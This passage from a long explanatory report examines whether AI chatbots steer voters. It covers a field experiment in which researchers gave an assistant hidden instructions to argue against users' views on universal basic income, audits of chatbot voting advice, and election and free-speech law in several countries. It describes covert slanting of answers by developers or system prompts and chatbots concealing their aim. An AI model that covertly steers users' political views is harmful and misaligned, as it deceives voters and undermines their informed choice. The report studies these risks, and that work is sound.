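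If the effect matches the Canadian one and does not fade, Ruiz would overtake Dean after about 55,000 conversations. If it matches the American one and fades, she would need about 568,000, which is more than half the number of voters. The number of conversations needed depends far more on these assumptions than on small differences between models.

The calculation assumes that ordinary voters would respond like paid participants, that each would stay for a full conversation, and that Dean's campaign would do nothing in response. All three assumptions favour Ruiz. Getting people to talk to a campaign's chatbot is also difficult. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter on a policy costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They still concluded that ordinary methods were much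 easier to use on a large scale. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Voters already use popular assistants, so whoever controlled one could reach half the city without paying for anyone's attention, and Dean's campaign could not answer arguments it did not know about. But a slant mild enough to go unnoticed would presumably persuade fewer people. If it had a tenth of the American effect and reached 500,000 voters, it would move the margin by 1,320 votes before any of the effect faded. That could decide a very close race, but not this one. Experiments with open argument cannot show how much smaller the effect of a hidden slant would be, so the tenth is an assumption.

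### What the participants knew

According to the supplement to Lin and colleagues' study, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained only afterwards that they had instructed the AI to change people's preferences. Nature Asia (2025) reported instead that people in the experiments were aware that the AI would try to persuade them. The supplement is the better source because it sets out the procedure step by step.

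The participants therefore did not know about the instruction, but they could see the argument. A Harris supporter who reads three messages about why Trump is the better candidate can tell which side the chatbot is on. In the book experiment, by contrast, the chatbot presented five titles and quietly favoured one.

The AI Security Institute's participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but this may have mattered little. In the 2025 experiment on immigration, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots present themselves as human and others as AI, and both were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. Telling voters that they are talking to a machine may do little to protect them from its arguments. The chatbots in all of these studies were told to argue for one side, and none was told to look balanced while leaving out half the story, as the reply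 about Ruiz's housing record did.

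## Does hidden political steering work in everyday use?

The mayoral race example assumed that a hidden slant would have a tenth of the effect of open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured both in the same pool of people in a field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They found that eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, a ratio close to the one assumed. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and shifts expressed in SDs can be compared between studies. For a political opinion, 0.36 SD is a large shift and 0.034 SD is a very small one.

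### The eight-week experiment

The researchers built their own assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who signed up could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. They spent about four weeks getting used to the new one, doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

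The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. For the remaining 1,422, the model had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The model could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The platform deleted closing paragraphs in which a mention looked forced. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

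Universal basic income should have been an easy topic for steering, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in what people think of it.

| Compared with the control group | Hidden steering, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
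| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Agreement that it felt biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The estimated effect was 0.034 SD, but the data are consistent with anything from no effect to 0.069 SD. Seven weekly surveys during the study detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

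Many participants never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the model had mentioned UBI to only a third of the hidden-steering group. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics to talk about. By the end, 60% of the hidden-steering group had seen at least one mention, but the model raised UBI in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

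### Why exposure explains only part of the gap

If hidden steering affected only the 60% who saw a mention of UBI, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. That is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate a slightly larger effect, 0.068 SD, for people who received the argument. They divided by 51% instead of 60% because the model sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its assigned side.

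The brevity of the hidden steering probably explains much of the rest. The median hidden-steering conversation had 54 words in sentences naming UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Those sentences also appeared in replies about something else, whereas people in the open conversation could raise objections and get answers. When the model argued against UBI, it often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

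Repeating the brief mentions didn't seem to make them more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the model would have an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The ten-to-one ratio may overstate the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while some of the hidden mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the model an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect of hidden steering was 0.099 SD. This only suggests that the effect fades, because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later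 but dropped it because the effect of hidden steering was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

### What the participants noticed

The hidden-steering group agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. Both differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. These averages don't show how many people noticed the steering, because a small rise could mean that a few people noticed clearly or that many had a faint suspicion. The consent form had warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

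The group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (0.11 SD for each). Velez and colleagues conclude that steering users would hurt a company commercially, and that pushing harder for a larger effect would make the steering easier to notice. Their reasoning is plausible, but the evidence of commercial harm is weak. The differences were barely statistically significant, and the group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

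### When the user raises the subject

A side test in July, before the main experiment, produced a much larger effect. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them, and to steer web searches toward favourable studies. The others got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of the hidden argument on UBI. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

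Velez and colleagues ran this test partly to check that their models could persuade anyone, and they compare it to an open conversation because participants had to discuss the topic. But the slant was hidden, since they instructed the model never to disclose its aim or lean. The test is therefore their closest evidence on what happens when someone asks about a subject and gets an answer with a hidden slant. Its weaknesses are that the researchers did not preregister it and that they report no figures on whether participants noticed the slant.

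### Why shopping was different

In the book experiment, concealed persuasion nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The shoppers had come to the chatbot for a recommendation. They were all shown sponsored books, and they chose within the same session, before the effect could fade.

Political subjects seldom come up in ordinary use. On Velez and colleagues' platform, economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Only 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, even though every participant was a registered voter and the vote was weeks away. The effect of steering in August could also fade before the November vote.

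The two chatbots also had different tasks. The bookshop's chatbot had to promote one of several books that all matched the customer's request, while the assistant in the field experiment had to argue against what the person already believed. The contrast therefore doesn't show that politics is immune to hidden steering. A voter who photographs a ballot and asks a chatbot whom to choose is like the shopper, because the voter has raised the subject, wants a recommendation and may have already begun filling in the ballot.

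### How many voters asked

Estimates of how many Americans used AI for election information before the November 2026 midterms depend heavily on what the survey asked. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of adults had done so. A September poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

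Such use looks much rarer in company records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for.

The poll and the records conflict less than they seem to, because the poll counts people and the records count conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a week and asks for voting advice once in eight weeks does so in 1 of 80 conversations. If a tenth of users did this, such requests would make up 1 in 800 conversations, or about 0.13%. That is still well above 0.01%, but the poll included people who only planned to ask, and requests probably cluster just before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of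 US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, ten times the September share.

Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide when the question was about a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters know least about these contests, and in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, chatbots swayed people without a strong view the most.

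### What the chatbots told them

In an audit in the last days before the vote, the Algorithms+Elections Project, a group at Princeton, asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the slant of each answer without knowing which setting produced it. They found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

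With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further toward the user's own party than with memory off. The sources and tone were much the same, so the difference seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary, and the difference is tiny. The comparison also can't detect whether ChatGPT favours one party with every user, because that bias would appear under both settings and cancel out.

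Some voters who persisted got chatbots to recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups, help with tactical voting and a way to stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat, Nithya Raman. In Georgia, a libertarian asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian and got an answer after telling it to go by voting records. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong as well as recommending candidates.

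Nothing suggests that anyone had rigged the advice Taylor received, which followed from the goal she had given. But she would have had trouble telling if someone had. One voter in the same article checked some of the links behind Claude's summaries. Another filled out a ballot in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done.

Sycophancy could affect such advice too. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University says voters may become more confident in the way they already leaned without learning much. Yamil Velez, who worked on the field experiment, told The New York Times (which first published the article about Taylor) that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. Campaign strategists have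 begun publishing material in chatbot-friendly formats such as bullet points. Velez still thinks it matters what voters would do without chatbots, since few would spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office.

### Campaigns that start the conversation

Campaigns can use AI to contact voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number used it to hold text conversations with voters before the midterms. The campaigns gave the models approved material and instructions on how to engage people. One such system can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Some also tried to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used the texts as another way to make voters feel listened to.

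These conversations resemble the open arguments in survey experiments more than hidden steering, because a voter who knows that a campaign sent the text can guess whose side it takes. They also avoid the shortage of openings that limited the field experiment, because a campaign can raise any subject it likes, though the voter can ignore the message.

### Is the influence missing?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and changing a view they already hold is harder still, so strong results from paid conversations may not carry over outside the laboratory. The field experiment, published almost three months later, supports Simon on both points. The model rarely had a chance to make its case, and its brief arguments had little effect when it did. Velez and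 colleagues add that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

People who remain worried can point to how persuasive the models have become. In *Import AI 462* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the researchers whose AI beat champion debaters as writing that it remains to be seen "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised". The debate result shows what a chatbot can do once a conversation is under way, but it doesn't address Simon's doubt that many such conversations will happen.

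A better reply is that rare conversations can still matter. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data from April and May and classed about half a percent of US conversations as political. Its category was narrower than the one in Anthropic's later count, which covered all political and social topics. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But according to the analysis, Facebook executives used to point out that politics was only about 6% of what users saw, which did little to calm fears about elections. A reader commented on the analysis that people presumably ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they seek out may affect them more than one a researcher shows them. The field experiment could not test this, because its model slipped UBI into conversations about other things.

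Small effects can also decide close races, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half of Dean's 502,500 voters used an assistant that quietly favoured Ruiz, and 1% of them changed sides, matching the shift in support for the $1,500 payment. About 2,500 people would switch, each taking a vote from Dean and giving one to Ruiz, which would wipe out Dean's lead of 5,000. However, the true shift in support for the payment could easily be zero, as the 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. The researchers also paid participants to keep using the assistant and chose an issue on which opinions should move easily. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

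A determined company might steer users more effectively than the experiment did. The researchers deliberately kept their instruction restrained and put it only in the system prompt, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. A developer could also slant only the answers to people who ask about the election, so that nobody would see an odd political remark in a reply about their taxes. None of these studies tested that kind of steering on voters facing a real choice, and an experiment that did so secretly could change votes in a real election.

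## Does election law reach a chatbot that favours a candidate?

Election law mostly regulates money and the people who spend it. It limits what campaigns can raise or spend, makes them report it, and requires many advertisements to name who paid for them. How much of this applies to a chatbot depends on who, if anyone, meant it to favour a candidate. Ruiz's campaign might put a chatbot on its website and instruct it to win votes. The developer of a popular assistant might want Ruiz to win and quietly tilt its answers, as in the second reply about housing. Or the assistant might give that same reply because of something in its training data, without anyone at the company knowing.

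US federal campaign law covers little outside federal elections, so this section assumes Ruiz and Dean are running for Congress. Courts and regulators have decided very little about chatbots, so most of the conclusions below come from applying existing rules to the three cases.

| Law | Campaign's own chatbot | Developer's deliberate tilt | Unintended lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal campaign law | Spending reported, sponsor named on the website | Mostly missed, unless replies call for a vote or the campaign is involved | Missed |
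| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Covered, though a party's own labelling duties are less clear | Arguably covered | Missed |
| UK election law | Sponsor named, spending limited | Sponsor not named, spending rules might apply | Missed |
| Canada Elections Act | Costs reported, sponsor named only with paid placement | Mostly missed | Missed |

### A campaign runs the chatbot

In the United States, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971. Ruiz's campaign must report what it spends on the chatbot, like any other expense, and its website must say who paid for the site. According to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022), a political committee must include this notice on all its public websites, and in its emails when it sends more than 500 that are substantially similar. A campaign whose model writes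 a different email to each voter might argue that the email rule does not apply because no two are substantially similar.

The notice doesn't have to mention AI. In September 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* noted that no federal statute or regulation specifically addressed AI in campaigns. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked the FEC for such a regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports that the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretation of its existing ban on candidates fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent. A chatbot that openly works for Ruiz does not claim to speak for an opponent.

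Outside groups have more freedom, because most duties to name a sponsor apply only to a "public communication". In *Internet Communications* (2006), the FEC extended that category online only to paid advertisements on other people's websites. The current definition, in the eCFR's *Public communication*, covers messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's website, device, app or advertising platform. If Ruiz's supporters pay an app to host their chatbot and it asks for votes, it needs a notice. A nonprofit that isn't a political committee can run the same chatbot on its own website without one, but it must report spending of more than $250 a year on messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat.

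If a group works with a campaign, its spending may count as a contribution, which the law limits, or forbids if the money comes from a corporation. The usual test for coordinated messages again depends largely on whether they are public communications. In a case about emails involving Donald Trump's campaign, the accused argued that emails fall outside that definition, and the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* found no reason to believe the accused had broken the law. But Policy Soapbox describes an appeals court ruling that the FEC was wrong to dismiss a complaint about millions of dollars in undisclosed coordinated spending for Hillary Clinton's campaign. That dispute was over an exemption for unpaid internet messages. On the court's reasoning, the cost of building a chatbot with a campaign could count as a contribution even if publishing its replies is free.

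The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, is broader. It covers messages by or for a political actor that are normally paid for, produced in-house or part of a campaign. A label must identify the sponsor and the election and show whether the message was targeted. Ruiz's chatbot falls within the definition because in-house messages count. However, the labelling duties fall mainly on companies that sell or publish advertising, and it is less clear how they bind a party on its own website. The regulation also forbids using profiles based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, to target online political advertisements. A chatbot that learns a voter's views and adjusts its pitch comes close to this, but lawmakers had in mind systems that choose who sees an advertisement. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by ending political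 advertising in the EU, but their decision does not affect a party's own chatbot.

British law requires campaign material to carry an imprint, a line naming the person responsible for it and anyone they acted for. Since November 2023 the rule has covered digital material, including unpaid material if it comes from a party, candidate or registered campaigner. A chatbot's replies are text in electronic form, so they seem to count as digital material.

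The UK also has a crime of undue influence, which covers violence, threats, intimidation and deception about how an election is run, such as telling Dean's supporters the wrong polling day. A separate offence covers false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Neither offence covers a one-sided argument that only leaves out a fact, such as the reply about Ruiz, which didn't mention how few of the approved flats had been finished.

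### Canada and the price of placement

Canada regulates partisan advertising before and during elections. Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Quebec, identifies the main gap. Elections Canada treats online content as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, meaning a charge for space or access to an audience. A party that puts a chatbot on its own website to persuade voters pays no such charge, so it does not have to tell them who is speaking, though it must report the cost of building and running the chatbot as an election expense.

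Lin, who also led the study of voters in three national elections, makes five proposals:

- Elections Canada should say that chatbots promoting or opposing a candidate are a distinct category requiring disclosure, and compare them to canvassers, whose work the law already treats as partisan activity.
- Paying an app to host such a chatbot, or paying per conversation to reach users, should count as a placement cost.
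- Campaigns should itemise what they spend on chatbots, including development that took place before the election.
- During regulated periods, the chatbot should state throughout the conversation that it is an AI and who sponsors it. The sponsor should keep a written set of its instructions for officials to inspect.
- A narrow new law should require the same two notices all year round.

The first three are quick to adopt because they need only new guidance. Lin goes further and suggests that the computing cost of each reply resembles a placement cost. This comparison is weak, because an ordinary web page also costs money to serve and Elections Canada does not call it advertising.

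The duty to keep instructions would help most against hidden steering, because an official could check whether Ruiz's campaign had told the chatbot to leave out the 400 finished flats. A label would only let voters know that the campaign is speaking. Lin would exempt news organisations, academic research and individual voters' non-commercial use.

Existing liability law is a poor substitute. Lin cites a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable to a passenger for wrong information from its website chatbot. Unlike that passenger, a voter who chose Ruiz after a misleading conversation can't put a figure on the loss and probably doesn't know there was one.

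### A developer tilts its own assistant

When the developer itself tilts the answers towards Ruiz, nobody buys an advertisement and the campaign may not know. Under US law, the tilt would probably be an illegal corporate contribution if the developer had agreed on it with Ruiz's campaign. A developer acting alone could spend as much as it liked, because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that corporations may spend independently on elections. It would have to report the spending only if the replies expressly called for Ruiz's election, which the reply about housing does not do.

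The ban on foreign money has a similar limit. It covers state and local elections, so it would apply to the original race for mayor. But a federal court ruled in 2011, in *Bluman v. FEC*, that the ban on spending applies only to messages that expressly advocate for or against a candidate. A developer abroad could tilt its model toward Ruiz without express advocacy. Canada's ban looks stronger as written, since it forbids foreigners to knowingly spend money on directly promoting or opposing a candidate during an election. The EU bars most foreign sponsors from buying political advertising services in the three months before a vote, but a developer that tilts its own assistant doesn't need to buy those services.

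The FEC does not appear to have ruled on a chatbot's voting advice, and the closest precedent is about spam filters. During the 2020 campaign, researchers at North Carolina State University signed up 102 email accounts to candidates' mailing lists. In accounts where the researchers left the mail untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Microsoft's Outlook marked more Democratic emails as spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). Republican committees complained that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Joe Biden's campaign.

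The commissioners rejected the complaint by 6 votes to 0, according to the FEC's record of *MUR #7991*. *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) explains that a contribution must have the purpose of influencing a federal election. Even assuming that the filter treated the parties differently, the commissioners found that Google had credibly described a commercial purpose, protecting users from spam, though it had not specifically explained the difference. The study also stated that there was no reason to suspect a deliberate attempt to influence voters.

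An outsider who measured a large slant in a chatbot would therefore still need evidence of the developer's purpose. The FEC wants some evidence of purpose before it opens an investigation, but the best evidence is in prompts and internal messages that only an investigation would uncover. The developer could also claim a commercial reason for the slant, such as users rating the slanted answers more highly.

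British spending rules avoid part of this problem. Spending by a group that isn't a party counts if one can reasonably regard the material as intended to influence voters, even if it also has another purpose. An official could apply that test to the chatbot's replies without reading anyone's emails. The group must notify the Electoral Commission once it spends more than £10,000, and it may spend no more than £700 promoting a single parliamentary candidate without permission. But adding one sentence to a system prompt costs almost nothing, however many voters it reaches. An official could count a share of the cost of running the assistant, but no court seems to have decided how to work out that share. The imprint rule doesn't help either, because unpaid material from an ordinary company doesn't need an imprint.

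The EU definition comes closest to covering a chatbot's tilt towards a candidate. Besides messages from political actors, it includes messages that are "liable and designed" to influence how people vote, and in-house work can qualify without payment. An authority would still have to prove that the chatbot's messages were designed to influence votes. Canada's rules are harder to apply because the tilt has no placement cost. Lin's year-round notice would cover this chatbot, along with any other deployed for partisan persuasion, but a developer hiding its tilt would be unlikely to display the notice voluntarily.

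### Nobody intended it

When a chatbot favours a party unintentionally, officials have no sponsor to identify or purpose to prove. The best evidence that this happens comes from the Netherlands. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting aids, which match users' views to parties' positions. Its report, *AP warns* (2025), found that the chatbots ranked the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Some parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, hardly ever ranked first, even when the user's answers exactly matched their positions.

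The authority blamed the way chatbots work, including unverifiable training data and outdated web pages. It did not find the bias intentional, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*. It punished nobody, but advised voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, asked developers to prevent such use, and said that systems giving this advice should meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) warned that late deciders were especially exposed. A week after the authority's warning, D66, a party the chatbots had seldom put first, won the most votes, so the bias didn't decide the election, though it may have taken some votes from other parties. In March 2026, the authority warned that chatbots were ignoring local parties before the municipal elections, NL Times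 reported.

### Brazil bans the advice itself

Brazil has a rule that applies even without a payment or a sponsor. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs elections and judges disputes about them, adopted *Resolução nº 23.755* in March 2026. Companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, even when a user asks them to. They also may not favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. On its face, this covers both deliberate and accidental bias.

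In April, The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still telling people who the best candidate was. The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio put about a dozen questions to seven chatbots before the rule and again two months after it. Its report, *Boca de IA* (2026), found that the share of answers ranking candidates rose from 66% to 78%. Meta AI's share rose from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced the underlying model in April, while DeepSeek's fell from 73% to 36%.

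With so few questions, a handful of answers can change these percentages a lot. The institute also counted any ranking, whatever the criterion. In one answer it published, Claude declined to name the best candidate and then listed the candidates by poll standing. If that breaks the rule, it is hard to see how a chatbot could describe an election at all, since every list has to start with someone. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports a survey by the Getulio Vargas Foundation in which 98.7% of answers naming both leading candidates put President Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro. The article adds that this is not a sign of political preference. One innocent explanation is that Lula was the sitting president.

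Lawyers doubted from the start that the court could ban chatbots from offering election advice. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, Fernando Neisser says that a resolution can fill in the details of a law but cannot create a new unlawful act. João Victor Archegas, who works at the institute behind the audit, expected it to be hard to make foreign companies comply. Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, reports that eleven platforms filed the compliance plans the court had demanded, with ways to avoid recommending votes. The electoral prosecutor's office also opened a procedure on AI companies suspected of breaking the rules, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*.

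In one complaint to the court, a coalition of parties accused Facebook's Brazilian company of restricting the reach of its posts and neglecting its duties on AI tools, among other things. The TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) records that the full court confirmed seventeen urgent orders and that the judge in charge later found the complaint partly justified. According to the same document, this fast procedure leaves no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence, so complainants must have their proof ready from the start. The March resolution lets judges shift the burden of proof to the other side when digital manipulation is too hard to demonstrate, but only for synthetic content such as faked video, so it doesn't help someone who suspects a chatbot of favouring a candidate.

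### What US law lets a government forbid

A copy of Brazil's ban would almost certainly fail in an American court. It would restrict political speech because of its content, and the First Amendment allows that only if the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, a test called strict scrutiny. Commercial advertising gets less protection. A government may ban misleading advertisements, and may restrict truthful ones if doing so directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. This is why the FTC can act against a bookshop's misleading chatbot, while its proposed statement on ideological steering met free-speech objections.

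The First Amendment's protection of political speech has no general exception for misleading statements. The Supreme Court rejected a blanket exception for falsehoods in 2012, and federal appeals courts then struck down Minnesota's law against false campaign statements in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016.

Laws on election deepfakes, realistic fakes of a person's image or voice, have run into the same trouble. California passed two in 2024, one barring people from spreading materially deceptive election content around an election and the other requiring large platforms to block or label it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first for violating free speech, and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge in January 2025, but on procedural grounds. The judge held that one challenger made parody,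 which the law did not cover, and that the other had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. A law against the tilted reply about Ruiz would be even harder to defend, because that reply contains only true statements, while these laws dealt with fabricated scenes.

Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules. They ask whether a rule is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, and in *Citizens United* eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement to name a political advertisement's sponsor. Some disclosure rules have still failed. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. In 2019 an appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites. A duty to disclose that a chatbot has been deliberately made to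 favour a candidate stands a much better chance than a ban, especially if it applies only to large companies.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

All this assumes that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. The best-known ruling on that question comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. She sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, summarises the company's argument that the replies were expressive content, comparable to music or games.

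On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among the claims. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a report published by Middle Tennessee State University.

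Judge Conway's ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. She issued it before either side had presented evidence, it left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and it doesn't bind other courts. The case has reportedly settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that Conway was wrong, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* called her analysis cursory. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the ruling with a Georgia state court's suggestion that such output could be expressive. The case also involved a companion chatbot talking to a child, and the claim to protection is stronger for an assistant answering a question about housing policy.

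### A developer's right to take sides

A developer defending a chatbot that favours Ruiz over Dean would compare itself to a newspaper. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and an editor may lawfully play down Dean's record. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court said that a social media company also expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. An instruction to present Ruiz favourably expresses a view more plainly than most of those standards do.

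The developer could add that an official would have to enforce neutrality. That official would decide how warmly a chatbot should describe the official's own party, and could punish companies for accurate but unwelcome answers. Users also have an interest, since some may want an assistant with a point of view.

The newspaper comparison is weakest on secrecy. Newspaper readers know whose editorial they are reading and can discount it, but users of a general assistant don't know that the company has picked a candidate. It is also less clear who is speaking, because no editor read the reply before it went out. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI. If the developer advertised its assistant as impartial, that advertisement is commercial speech, which the government may punish if it misleads.

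These objections support a duty to disclose much better than they support a ban. Under such a duty, the developer could favour Ruiz, as a newspaper may, if it said so. The duty would not address an unintended lean, although the developer's claim to free speech is weakest there, because a company that didn't know its chatbot favoured Ruiz can hardly say it was expressing an opinion.

### How European courts weigh it

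Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether a restriction is proportionate, and weighs the right to fair elections against free speech. Canada's courts reason similarly, and have upheld spending limits on campaigners that the US Supreme Court would reject.

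The European Court of Human Rights has rejected one British limit on political speech and upheld another. Before the 1992 election, Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, distributed leaflets on the candidates' views. British law then allowed someone outside a campaign to spend only £5 on informing voters about a candidate. In 1998 the court found this limit disproportionate because it came close to a complete ban. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the court voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority stressed that broadcasting is powerful and that Animal Defenders could still campaign elsewhere, including online.

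A rule that chatbots must name a political sponsor would probably pass this test easily. A ban on deliberate hidden tilts has a reasonable chance of passing, since a company could still publish its views under its own name. But a government defending such a ban would want to show that chatbots have something like the power of television. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden arguments barely moved opinions, would make that harder.

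## Do chatbots steer religious choices, and does any law forbid it?

A change of religion is harder to study than a purchase or a vote because it can take years and produces no receipt or ballot. Researchers have measured how chatbots reply to people who are thinking of converting, but not what those people do afterwards.

### How 20 models answered would-be converts

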